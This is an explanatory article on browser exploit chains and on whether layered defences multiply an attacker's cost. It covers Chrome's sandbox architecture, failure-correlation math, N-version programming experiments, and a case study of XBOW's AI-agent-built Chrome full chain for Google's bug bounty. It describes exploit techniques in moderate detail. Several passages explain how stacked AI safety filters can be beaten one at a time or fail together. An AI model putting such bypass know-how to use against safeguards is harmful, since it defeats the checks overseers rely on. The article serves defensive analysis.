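# Browser exploit chains and whether layers of defence multiply an attacker's cost

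## How a browser is layered and what an exploit chain is

A browser exploit chain is a series of attacks on a web browser in which each attack uses the access gained by the previous one. Attackers need a chain because a modern browser divides its work among several processes (running programs with separate memory) and gives the ones that handle web pages almost no access to the rest of the computer. Exploiting one flaw usually gives an attacker control of one such process. To reach the user's files from there, the attacker needs a second flaw and often a third.

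A vulnerability, or bug, is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its designers meant to forbid. An exploit is a working method of using one or more vulnerabilities to gain control of a program or system. A sandbox limits what running code can access, and a sandbox escape is an exploit that extends an attacker's control from inside those limits to outside them. A full chain starts from a web page and ends with code running outside the browser's sandbox.

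Security engineers often cite the browser as an example of layered defence that works, because an attacker has to work to break every layer. They contrast it with a series of trained AI filters, where one well-chosen input may get through all of them at once. Whether the browser is a good example depends on what its layers are and how much work each one still takes to break once the layer before it is broken.

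### Splitting the browser in two

When someone opens a web page, their browser usually runs JavaScript written by a stranger. It also decodes images, fonts and video with large libraries written mostly in C and C++. Nobody vets any of this content beforehand, and an attacker can cheaply put a hostile page in front of people. In 2008 Barth, Jackson and Reis described the design of Chromium, the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome, in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*. They estimated that a web address, a valid certificate and a server cost about $5 in total, and in an earlier study they had drawn a quarter of a million visitors for about $50.

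Other browsers of the time ran as a single unit, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in the image decoder of Firefox 3 or Safari 3.1 could typically do anything the logged-in user could, including install software. Barth and colleagues described a browser in two parts. The "rendering engine", which runs in what Chrome's developers now call the renderer process, parses the page and runs its JavaScript under tight restrictions. The "browser kernel", now the browser process, keeps the cookies and passwords, interacts with the operating system, and acts for the renderers on request. Most of the dangerous parsing happens in the rendering engine. For example, when a website supplies a small icon, the browser kernel downloads the file but never decodes it. It passes the bytes to a renderer, which returns a plain bitmap.

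To estimate how much the split would help, the three researchers took the 129 vulnerabilities that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008 and worked out where each would have been in Chromium. Fifty-four of them let an attacker run arbitrary code. Of those, 38 (about 70%) would have been in the sandboxed half and 11 in the privileged half. Eight of the 11 came from a failure to check input before passing it to the operating system. More sandboxing would not fix that, because some part of the browser has to make those calls. Few attackers needed a sandbox escape against those three browsers, so the 70% measures the share of these bugs that would have been inside the sandbox, not how hard the sandbox would have been to escape.

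The design aimed to stop malware, keylogging and file theft, but it deliberately did not try to protect one website from another. An attacker who took control of a renderer could collect the user's cookies for every site. Chrome later added Site Isolation, which prevents much of this by keeping different websites in different renderer processes and having the browser process block a renderer's requests for another site's data.

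### What the attacker holds after each step

Suppose someone opens a hostile page in an up-to-date copy of Chrome on a desktop computer. The page's script runs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, where the attacker usually starts. V8's developers wrote in 2024 that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer process, and that 60% of those bugs were in V8.

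Memory corruption means that a program writes to memory it should leave alone. The V8 team illustrates it with a made-up bug. The engine goes through a list, replacing certain numbers with words. Reading one of the items calls a function that the page supplied, and that function shrinks the list to a single entry. The engine doesn't check the length again, so it writes the word at the old position, in memory that no longer belongs to the list. The underlying mistake is failing to account for what the script might do in the meantime. Safer programming languages therefore help less than one would expect, because the compiler that turns JavaScript into machine code can contain the same mistake and produce code that does the stray write.

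A bug like this typically gives the attacker control of V8's heap, the area where the engine keeps JavaScript objects. Some of those objects used to contain raw memory addresses, and by overwriting one the attacker could reach the whole process's memory. The V8 sandbox removes those addresses. Chrome reserves a terabyte of address space for the engine and stores positions inside it as distances from its start, so a tampered distance still points inside the region. The engine reaches anything outside through a table that the attacker cannot modify. The attacker can still alter the page's JavaScript objects freely, but needs another bug, a V8 sandbox bypass, to run their own machine code in the process.

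The V8 sandbox slows typical workloads by around 1% or less. The V8 project's current description assumes that an attacker can read memory outside the sandbox's region, for example through side channels in the hardware, and the design aims only to stop harmful writes there. Its strength was still uncertain in March 2024, when Google began to accept bypasses in its bug bounty (its rewards for reported vulnerabilities) and the V8 team called that version a sort of "beta" release. The slides for *The V8 Heap Sandbox*, a 2024 talk at the security conference OffensiveCon, show an exploit chain with one more link, and the speaker left open how hard that link would be to break.

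In *SoK*, a survey of the parts of a browser that an attacker can reach, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,233 memory-corruption reports for Chrome and Firefox from 2016 to 2025, and classed 73 of the Chrome reports as V8 sandbox escapes. Bypasses are evidently not scarce, although a report of a flaw does not show that a working exploit exists.

With a V8 bug and a bypass, the attacker runs native code in the renderer process. Address randomisation makes this harder by loading code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so the attacker does not know where to find them. One leaked memory address can undo this protection, as Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*.

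The attacker now controls the website whose pages that process holds. Narayan and colleagues give the example of a victim who reads her mail in the browser and follows a link to a malicious page on the mail provider's domain. If the two pages share a renderer, the attacker can read and send her mail, and can answer password-reset requests from other services. Site Isolation does not prevent this because it separates whole domains, so drive.google.com and sites.google.com count as one site. It does help protect other sites. In Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers*, the developers commit to keeping a compromised renderer from accessing every other site's cookies, passwords and stored data. The protection is weaker on Android, where Chrome saves resources by giving a dedicated process only to some sites, chiefly those where the user has typed a password.

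An attacker who controls only the renderer does not control the computer, because the renderer sandbox uses the operating system's access controls to isolate the process. On Windows, according to Chromium's *Sandbox*, a renderer runs with an access token so restricted that the system denies it access to nearly every existing file or object. It cannot start another program, read the clipboard, or call the graphics portion of the Windows kernel. (The kernel is the core of the operating system and enforces the limits on every process.) The browser process opens almost everything the renderer uses.

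A captured renderer can still send requests to other processes, and attackers usually escape this way. Chrome's processes communicate through a message system called Mojo. Chromium's *IPC Reviews*, a guide for programmers who add new messages, compares the browser process to an operating-system kernel and the messages to system calls, the requests ordinary programs make to a kernel. Each message type gives an attacker a possible way into a process with far more power, so programmers who write the receiving code have to assume the sender is hostile.

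The guide's example of getting this wrong is a logic bug, a flaw in which the program's memory stays intact but the program follows the wrong rule. Suppose the browser process responds to a message by returning the cookies for whatever web address the renderer specifies. A normal renderer specifies only the address of the page it is showing, but a compromised one can specify the user's bank and receive the bank's cookies.

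Most of the bugs Zheng and colleagues count on this route are of the other kind. They found 207 memory-corruption reports that involve ordinary messages between processes, and in 173 of them the corruption occurs in a high-privilege process. A common form is the use-after-free, in which a program gives back a block of memory and later uses it anyway, when an attacker may already have filled it. Chrome defends against this with MiraclePtr, which counts the remaining references to a block and quarantines the freed block until none are left. Google reported in *MiraclePtr* (2024) that the defence had neutralised 57% of the 168 use-after-free bugs reported in privileged processes since its launch in 2022. MiraclePtr did not cover renderers at the time.

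In the survey, reports of memory corruption in Chrome triggered through the user interface, about 90% of them use-after-frees, rose to 112 in 2022 and then fell to 47, 22 and 7 over the next three years. Zheng and colleagues credit MiraclePtr. It probably explains most of the fall, but Google also downgraded the bugs it protects against by one severity level, and Chromium's current guidance does not treat them as security bugs, so people may have stopped reporting some of them. The survey notes that the defects themselves are still in the code.

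An attacker who gets code running in the browser process on a desktop has completed a full chain. That process runs with the user's privileges and without a sandbox, so the attacker can access the user's files and every site's cookies, but not the kernel or other accounts on the machine.

### Counting the bugs, and where the kernel comes in

The standard chain through V8 therefore takes three bugs: one in the engine, one in the V8 sandbox, and one that escapes the renderer sandbox. A chain that begins elsewhere in the renderer, such as in a font parser, may need only two, because the V8 sandbox confines only corruption in V8's own heap. Chromium's *Severity Guidelines* accordingly rate a chain that ends in code execution outside the sandbox as critical, and each bug in it lower.

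An attacker can use a kernel bug instead of attacking the browser process. Renderers must make some system calls to function, and a flaw in the kernel code that handles those calls lets an attacker bypass the rest of the browser. Chrome therefore blocks renderers from making Windows graphics calls, and on Linux and Android it also filters out system calls that renderers don't need. Zheng and colleagues found 78 reports of bugs on the system-call route, 43 of them for bugs that corrupt kernel memory.

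An attacker may also attack the kernel after taking over the browser process, to control the whole machine. How much they need to depends on the device. On a desktop, the user's own account already holds most of what a thief would want. Chromium's *Chrome Android Sandbox Design* explains that on Android the browser process runs inside the app sandbox that separates installed applications from each other. An attacker who controls all of Chrome on a phone therefore has Chrome's data, but needs another flaw in the operating system to reach the user's messages in another app.

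### Weaker sandboxes, and other browsers

The processes described so far have either almost no privilege or a great deal. Real browsers also have several kinds in between. Zheng and colleagues classify the main components of the three big browsers by the privilege of the process that runs them.

| Component | Chrome | Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript engine | very low | very low | very low |
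| Page parsing and layout | low | low | low |
| Image, audio and video decoding | low | very low | moderate |
| Graphics (GPU) | moderate | high, except on Windows | moderate |
| Network | moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Helper tasks such as printing | moderate | moderate | high |
| Browser process | high | high | high |

The survey lists all three browsers as having an internal sandbox around the JavaScript engine, but the design it cites is V8's, so that row may not be accurate for all three.

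The graphics row matters most to an attacker. A page can supply shaders, small programs for the graphics chip, and the browser compiles them in the GPU process, outside the renderer sandbox. *DarthShader* (Bernhard, Schiller and colleagues, 2024) explains that this process is an easier target on Windows because its sandbox has to be looser, to allow access to the graphics part of the kernel that Chrome denies to renderers. Their automated tests of shader compilers found 39 faults across Chrome, Firefox and Safari, and the Chrome team gave 15 of them entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

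Chrome's "moderate" also covers very different situations. Chromium's *Unsandboxed Processes by Platform*, last updated for Chrome 128, lists the network process as unsandboxed on Windows, Linux and Android, and the GPU process as unsandboxed on Android and most Linux systems. On Android, an unsandboxed helper process shares the browser process's identity, and no privilege boundary separates the two. If a page can directly trigger a memory bug in such a process, the attacker doesn't need an exploit chain.

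The bug counts are consistent with this. None of the 371 reports that Zheng and colleagues trace to scripts, including shaders, involves corruption in the browser process or the kernel. Bugs in the functions that pages can call to use graphics, audio, payments and the like more often affect other processes. Of the 485 reports in that group, 46% involve a process more powerful than the renderer, and 107 involve the GPU process, reached through WebGL, the older of the web's two main graphics interfaces. Reports in the survey's message and system-call category rose from 3 in 2016 to a peak of 93 in 2023. These counts depend on where people look for bugs as well as where the bugs are. More than half of the decade's 59 shader reports date from 2024, mostly because one academic project had built new tests for code that few had examined.

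Firefox has the same basic plan, with an unsandboxed main process and separate processes for web content, media decoding, graphics and network traffic. Some of its differences from Chrome favour the attacker. Its main process checks the certificates that websites present, and the survey found seven high-privilege bugs in that code with no counterpart in Chrome. Firefox went further than Chrome in using RLBox, a tool Narayan and colleagues built to sandbox individual third-party libraries inside the renderer. By 2020 Firefox was shipping it around a font library. Narayan and colleagues wanted to protect the website the user is visiting, so they thought sandboxing the JavaScript engine would be largely useless, because whoever controls the engine already controls the site. V8's developers instead wanted to keep the attacker from running native code, because sandbox escapes begin there.

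Safari decodes images and video in its GPU process for speed, and it runs some helper tasks in its most privileged process. Both choices bring hostile input, or messages from a compromised renderer, closer to valuable targets than they get in Chrome.

Chrome and Firefox have relied on some of the same media and graphics libraries, and a bug in a shared library can make both browsers vulnerable. They also share code in the next layer out, the sandbox, since according to Mozilla, which develops Firefox, the core of Firefox's sandbox on Windows is Chromium's code.

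## When layers add to an attacker's cost, multiply it, or do neither

The standard exploit chain against Chrome uses three bugs, whereas one was enough against Firefox or Safari in 2008. Each added layer usually adds to the work of building an attack rather than multiplying it. An attacker's cost can also mean the chance that the attack succeeds when launched, or how long it stays usable before a software update stops it. An extra layer changes each of these three measures by a different rule.

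### Guessing past two layers

Suppose a system has an outer layer and an inner layer, each of which stops 99 of every 100 random attempts, and an attempt succeeds only if it gets past both. If getting past the outer layer makes an attempt no more likely to get past the inner one, a condition engineers call independent failure, then 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and an attacker should expect to make about 10,000 tries. Under this condition, the expected number of tries is 1/(p₁ × p₂), where p₁ is the chance of passing the outer layer and p₂ is the chance of passing the inner one.

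The attacker can do much better if they can tell when they have beaten the outer layer. Suppose each attempt has two parts, one aimed at each layer. The attacker varies the outer part until it works, which takes about 100 tries, then keeps it and varies the inner part for about 100 more. The expected total is 1/p₁ + 1/p₂, or 200 tries. The layers are as strong as before and still fail independently, but the attacker can now beat them one at a time. This works only if the part that beat the outer layer keeps working when reused.

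CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) describes a flaw that let attackers guess a home Wi-Fi router's PIN in two halves. A device could join the network by supplying an eight-digit PIN, which allows 100 million combinations. When the PIN was wrong, the router's reply revealed whether the first four digits were right, so an attacker needed at most 10,000 tries to find them. The last digit was a checksum calculated from the others, so the second half took at most 1,000 more. That made 11,000 tries in total, instead of the ten million that the checksum alone would have left. Many routers also allowed unlimited guesses. One manufacturer, Technicolor, said its routers locked for five minutes after five failures, and that trying every PIN would then take almost eight days. The lockout slows the attack but leaves it practical.

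Layered AI filters can leak the same kind of information, and *STACK* (2025) describes an attack that beats a pipeline of them one at a time.

An attacker who gets no feedback can still succeed in 200 tries on average if the layers share a weakness. Suppose each layer on its own stops 99% of random attempts, but half the inputs that pass the outer layer also pass the inner one. The expected number of tries is 1/(p₁ × p(2|1)), where p₁ is the chance of passing the outer layer and p(2|1) is the chance that an input that has passed it also passes the inner one. That gives 1/(0.01 × 0.5), or 200. If every input that passes one layer passes both, the attacker needs 100 tries on average and the inner layer adds no protection. When one weakness or one input defeats several layers at once, engineers call it common-cause failure.

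### How a little dependence undoes a product

Two layers can fail together even if nothing connects them, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) showed this in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, using a result from the study of software reliability. In their model, each possible attack has its own probability of getting past each layer, and the two layers fail independently against any one attack. The chance that a randomly chosen attack passes both is then the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance of the two probabilities across attacks, which measures how far the attacks more likely to pass one layer are also more likely to pass the other.

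A made-up example shows how large the extra term can be. Suppose 1 attack in 50 is awkward, meaning it has an even chance of passing each layer, and both layers stop everything else. Each layer then stops 99% of attacks overall. But an awkward attack passes both layers a quarter of the time, so 1 attack in 200 gets through, and the attacker is back to 200 tries. This can happen even if the two layers come from different companies and share no code.

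Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the same relationship in terms of correlation. If ρ is the correlation between "this input passes the outer layer" and "this input passes the inner layer", the chance of passing both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

For two layers that each stop 99% of attempts, the formula gives the following.

| Correlation between the layers' failures | Expected tries to pass both |
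|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | about 5,000 |
| 0.1 | about 900 |
| 0.5 | about 200 |
| 1 (always fail together) | 100 |

A correlation of 0.01 halves the protection, and a tester would need about 100,000 random attempts to notice it. The problem is worse for strong layers, because p₁p₂ is then so small that almost any shared weakness is larger. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, argues that for protective barriers in general, even a small common cause can account for most failures of the whole arrangement when each barrier rarely fails by itself. In the two-layer example, a single flaw that lets 1 attempt in 1,000 past both layers cuts the expected number of tries from 10,000 to about 900.

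Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer still helps whenever it blocks anything that the other layer lets through. With half the inputs shared, the inner layer in the example still cuts successful attempts from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. A designer can do better than independent layers would by choosing layers with opposite weaknesses, so that the covariance is negative. Littlewood and Strigini advise anyone pairing intrusion detectors (programs that watch a network for signs of attack) to measure each detector separately on each type of attack, because the two with the best averages may miss the same things.

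Measuring layers one at a time can also mislead because attackers adapt. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around a language model. An attacker who optimises a prompt against one safeguard gets a different prompt from one who optimises against another, so two separate successes do not show that any single prompt beats both. The safeguards also run in sequence, and one that alters the prompt changes what the next receives. The assembled system could in principle be stronger or weaker than the separate figures suggest. In their tests, every comparison precise enough to show a difference found that attacks on the assembled system succeeded more often than the separate figures implied.

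### Building a chain, and keeping it working

Random guessing is a poor model of how someone builds a browser exploit, because the attacker studies the code for bugs and can test on their own copy of the browser. There they can see whether a stage worked and where it crashed. Because attackers can build a chain one stage at a time, they are close to the case with full feedback, and their costs add.

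*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) gives the general rule. An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into smaller goals. If the attacker needs every one of several steps, their costs add. If any one of the steps would do, only the cheapest counts. A chain of two exploits therefore costs the sum of their prices plus the cost of joining them, since the second exploit has to run with whatever access the first one gains. If two exploits cost $200,000 each and joining them costs $50,000, the chain costs $450,000. Multiplying the two prices wouldn't give a cost, because the result would be in square dollars.

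Littlewood and Strigini's example of several servers, each with its own password, has the same structure. They write that an attacker who has to guess all the passwords needs N times the effort for N servers, which is the sum of N equal efforts. If the servers share a back door, an attacker who finds it needs minimal extra effort to get into the rest. In a third case they describe, an attacker who takes over one server may be able to use it to subvert the others, so more servers give the attacker more places to start.

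The "cheapest counts" rule explains how a defender can strengthen a layer and gain little. In Schneier's illustration, a thief who wants to open a safe without special equipment can bribe someone who knows the combination for $20,000. If the owner raises that person's pay until the bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of the attack rises only to $60,000, presumably because the thief hires someone to make threats instead. An attacker who controls a Chrome renderer can similarly attack either the browser process or the kernel, so making the browser process harder to exploit raises the cost of a full chain only until the kernel becomes the cheaper route.

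Layers that only add to an attacker's cost can still keep attackers away. Building an exploit is mostly a fixed cost, because the attacker pays it once and can then use the exploit on many people. A $1 million chain costs $1,000 per victim if it is used on a thousand people, but the full $1 million if a spy uses it on one. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, modelled how that initial cost affects criminals who attack at scale. The model predicts that they put off building new exploits, mostly choose vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, and prefer to use only one vulnerability for each version of a program. Needing a second or third bug may therefore be enough to deter them, while a government with a specific target and a large budget may still pay for the chain.

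The success rates of the stages in a finished chain do multiply. If three stages each work 80% of the time and fail independently, the whole chain works 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the time. Retries raise that rate if a failed attempt does not alert the victim.

The same arithmetic applies to how long a chain lasts. If the bug behind each stage has a probability of 0.8 of surviving a month unfixed, all three survive the month with probability 0.51. At that rate, half of all single bugs are fixed within a little over three months, while half of all three-bug chains are broken within about one. A software maker can break the chain by fixing any one of the bugs, even if it doesn't know about the other two.

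When one exploit in a three-stage chain stops working, the attacker only has to replace that one, because the other two still work. If each stage has a one-in-five chance of failing in a given month, the average monthly replacement cost is a fifth of the three stages' combined price, so the costs again add. But if defenders catch the chain in use, they may recover and fix all three bugs together. If bugs were only ever fixed this way, with the same one-in-five chance each month, the chain would survive a month with probability 0.8, just as a single bug would, but the attacker would have to replace all three exploits when it failed.

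### An experiment on the independence assumption

Both the 10,000 tries and the 51% assume independence. Software engineers once made the same assumption about systems that people's lives depended on. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will almost never be wrong on the same input. By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 was using a pair of separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways were using the same approach for signals around Gothenburg.

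*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a shared set could have removed the same common mistakes from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests.

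Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number of inputs with shared failures would have been about 127, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

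The programmers had not copied from each other, since every common fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis turned up at both universities, 3,000 miles apart. Four of the 27 had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. Littlewood and Strigini's awkward attacks have the same effect on layers of defence, which tend to fail against the same attacks.

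The paper drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a founder of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had not tested the method properly, because the students who wrote the programs had worked casually on a small class project, with too little testing and no rigorous development process. They also said their own experiments were run more carefully and found very few identical faults.

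Around 1990, Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA studies had counted identical faults and had never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, and only the failures affect a voting system's result. Knight and Leveson added that their students' programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also argued that the UCLA specification was so detailed that it left the programmers little room to differ.

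The reply is more convincing than its critics on whether the versions fail independently. Its strongest evidence is a separate NASA-led study of 20 programs, which also found that failures were not independent. That study used a development method close to UCLA's, and Kelly was one of the researchers. The critics had a fair point about scale, since Knight and Leveson's programs were only a few hundred lines long, and the two had said from the start that their result might not extend to other programs.

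They had also never claimed that voting was useless. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, while groups of three taking a majority vote failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that the groups of three would have failed on roughly one input in a million, about 40 times less often than they did.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the test with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. The agents received the original missile specification and produced 48 versions that passed the 200 tests. The versions failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against an expected 115. Using a different model, another company's tool or another programming language did not remove the overlap, and many versions made the same mistake about which circle encloses three points. Majority voting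 in groups of three cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, mostly by outvoting one version that failed 10,469 times. Voting did little about the shared mistake. At the 95th percentile, single versions failed 429 times and groups of three failed 419 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming problems and twelve models, which partly answers the objection that this evidence concerns one small program. Voting among three or five versions produced less than half the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all the versions.

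These experiments do not show that a browser's layers fail together. The 27 programs did the same job on the same input, while V8, the V8 sandbox and the browser process do different jobs, so their programmers have less reason to make the same mistake. But the experiments used random test inputs, whereas attackers look for weaknesses that two programs share. For browsers too, separate authors and separate code are not evidence of independent failure, so somebody has to check how the layers fail under attack.

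### What to ask of a layered defence

The 10,000-try calculation holds for a particular set of layers only if beating one layer doesn't help the attacker beat the next. Captured code, a leaked memory address or an input that fools two filters can each make the next layer easier to beat than it would be on its own.

The attacker's effort also depends on whether they can work on the layers separately. If they can test against one layer at a time and keep what works, the total effort is the sum of the effort for each layer, even if the layers are independent. The defender can sometimes prevent this by hiding which layer blocked an attempt, but not when the attacker has their own copy of the whole system.

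Finally, the attacker's cost depends on whether one fix breaks the whole attack. If it does, each added stage gives the defender another chance to stop the attack by accident, and the attacker has to keep paying to replace what breaks. The replacement cost depends on how many of the other stages still work after the fix.

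## The XBOW Chrome chain of August 2026

In August 2026 XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, combined three unfixed Chrome bugs into a full exploit chain. A Windows user only had to open a web page for it to start a program outside the browser's sandbox. Google paid XBOW $250,000, the most it offers for a single report. The chain is a useful check on the cost rules because XBOW explained what caused each bug and how it organised the work.

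XBOW researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt built the chain by directing AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) shows a web page opening the computer's calculator, a harmless program that researchers traditionally launch to prove they could have launched any other. The page ran in a signed copy of Chrome Beta, the public test version released some weeks before the stable one. The signature means Google built this copy, so XBOW had not compiled its own with protections switched off.

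The version was most likely Chrome 152. Google (2026) released an iPhone beta of Chrome 152 in July, and Google's *Chrome 152* (2026) dates the stable release to August 25, eighteen days after XBOW finished the chain.

### The V8 bug: a constant that could change

V8 compiles the frequently run parts of a page's script into fast machine code, and Maglev is its mid-tier compiler. The fast code relies on assumptions, such as that a certain variable always holds a number. When an assumption is false, V8 switches to slower code that can handle any value, a step called deoptimisation. V8 first has to create the JavaScript objects that the slower code expects, because the fast code may have used bare values instead of creating those objects in memory.

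V8 often stores a fractional number in its own small object, or box. Scripts can change the contents of some boxes, so V8's source code states that its compilers may treat a box as a constant only if its contents can never change. Maglev, one of these compilers, broke this rule. During deoptimisation, it could put the same changeable box into several of the objects it rebuilt. Those objects then shared a number when they should have been separate, so changing it in one also changed it in the others, while the compiler still treated the number as a constant.

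Compiled code doesn't recheck a constant, so if the constant changes, the code can read or write in the wrong place. Dolan-Gavitt's exploit could eventually read and write anywhere in the four-gigabyte region where V8 keeps most JavaScript objects.

Both of Chrome's barriers, the V8 sandbox and the renderer sandbox, were still in place.

### The WebP bug: an image that changed after the browser measured it

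An animated WebP file is an image made up of a series of frames, which Chrome's decoder turns into pixels. Dolan-Gavitt found that the decoder could measure an image, save the measurements, and then use them with image data that had since changed. This is a well-known kind of mistake, in which a program checks data and uses it later without making sure that nobody can alter it in between. In Chrome, it gave the attacker one write, at a location of their choosing, outside the region that the V8 bug had opened up.

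The V8 sandbox did not fail at anything it was meant to do, although Dolan-Gavitt calls this a V8 sandbox escape. The sandbox is meant only to stop direct writes outside its region, not to keep the data inside from changing. Its design assumes an attacker may control everything inside, and the OffensiveCon slides show a test tool that gives researchers that control so they can look for ways out.

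Judging by Dolan-Gavitt's description of the bug, Blink, the part of Chrome that lays out and draws pages, assumed that the image data would stay the same between measuring and decoding, which the sandbox, in his words, "deliberately does not enforce".

That assumption was fairly harmless before the V8 sandbox existed, because an attacker who controlled V8's memory had no need to trick an image decoder in the same process. The sandbox created a boundary inside the renderer. A lot of renderer code reads from V8's region, and it now has to handle that data as carefully as the browser process handles messages from a renderer.

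The V8 sandbox's strength therefore depends on code that its developers may not have written. A count of flaws only in the sandbox's own code would miss a bug like this one, and a survey that sorts bugs by component might list it under image decoding.

After the WebP bug, only the renderer sandbox still stood between the attacker and the user's files.

### The Crashpad bug: a process that had not stopped

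When part of Chrome crashes, a component called Crashpad collects information about the crash for Chrome's developers. It runs outside the renderer sandbox and has to examine the memory of the crashed process.

Crashpad was written as if the renderer it was examining had frozen. When it failed to read the renderer's memory, it treated the failure as permanent, although that memory could still change. The exploit used this to cause an overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of its memory. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes how the Crashpad bug turned the single write from the WebP stage into code running on the machine.

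At that point none of Chrome's barriers remained, and an attacker could have installed spyware or ransomware, or stolen the user's documents and passwords.

Dolan-Gavitt's chain escaped the renderer through a crash reporter instead of the browser process or the kernel, the two usual routes.

### Are the three bugs really unrelated?

The three bugs are in different parts of Chrome, which compile scripts, decode images and report crashes, and each needed its own fix. According to The Hacker News, Google fixed the Crashpad bug in the release of August 25 and the V8 bug on September 3. For the nine days in between, up-to-date copies of Chrome still had the V8 bug, but the chain no longer worked on them because its last stage relied on the Crashpad bug.

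They do have something in common, though. In each case, Chrome's code treated something as fixed that could still change.

| Part of Chrome | What the code wrongly took as fixed | What the attacker gained | When Google fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8's Maglev compiler | A number that a script could change | Control of the region that holds most JavaScript objects | September 3 |
| Animated-WebP decoder | Image data the decoder had already measured | One chosen write outside that region | During the Chrome 152 release cycle |
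| Crashpad | The memory of a renderer it believed had stopped | Code running outside the renderer sandbox | August 25 |

This resemblance makes the bugs easier to find, because someone who has learned to look for out-of-date assumptions can look for them in every layer. Knight and Leveson's programmers, working separately, also tended to go wrong in the same places. But the chain is not a common-cause failure, because no single input or flaw defeated two of the layers, and an attacker who knew about Maglev's mistake would still have had to find Crashpad's.

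Each stage also relied on the one before it. The WebP exploit used the control over memory gained from the V8 bug, and the Crashpad exploit used the write gained from the WebP bug. Chrome's designers expect this, since each sandbox is meant to contain an attacker who has already broken through the layer inside it. A designer can require only that breaking through one layer gives the attacker no more help with the next than the design allows, and the WebP bug shows how easily the surrounding code can give more.

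### How XBOW built the chain

XBOW did not ask one AI agent to attack Chrome from start to finish. It divided the work into five campaigns that ran in parallel:

- a broad search for vulnerabilities
- memory corruption in V8
- an escape from the V8 sandbox
- an escape from the renderer sandbox
- joining the stages together

The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas about possible flaws, built demonstrations and developed the exploit stages. XBOW's researchers chose the targets, supplied background knowledge, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches that were going badly and decided which parts to combine.

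The campaigns could run at the same time because nobody had to finish one stage before starting the next. The V8 test tool lets a researcher work on escaping the V8 sandbox without having a V8 bug. Chrome's code is mostly public, so a researcher can also build a copy whose renderer behaves as if it were already compromised, and use it to look for a way out of the renderer sandbox.

Each stage had a fixed interface that specified what it needed from the previous stage and what it passed to the next. If the V8 stage has to provide control over the JavaScript region, any V8 exploit that does so will fit. XBOW also developed backup routes, so it could replace a part without rebuilding the rest.

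According to The Hacker News, one version of the chain relied on a bug that Google already knew about, so XBOW replaced that part. A criminal could have kept using the bug until Google released a fix, but XBOW could not because it wanted a reward for new findings. The swap shows that repairing a chain can be cheap when the other stages still work and a spare is ready. But XBOW had already paid to find its spares, and that expense is part of the chain's cost.

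### How much the six days prove

XBOW built the chain from Sunday, August 2, to Friday, August 7, the week of the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences. From its logs of the agents' work, the company estimates that it used about $40,000 worth of model time, which is 16% of the reward.

Dolan-Gavitt says that before language models, a team of four would have needed about six to nine months to produce a full chain against Chrome. That is 24 to 36 person-months of skilled work, compared with six days for one researcher and his agents. He also writes that XBOW's first submission took two months.

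The comparison with a team of four understates the work behind the awarded chain. The Hacker News reports that XBOW set itself the challenge in January and spent two months on its first full Chrome chain. By August its researchers knew which parts of Chrome were worth examining and how to divide the work among agents. The six days show how long another chain takes a team that has already built one. A newcomer with the same model and $40,000 would probably have taken longer, and might have failed.

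The six-to-nine-month figure is also an experienced researcher's estimate, not a measurement, and it comes from a company with a product to sell. The roughly tenfold drop from two months to six days is firmer evidence because the same company built both chains, but it reflects both the tools and what XBOW learned on its first attempt.

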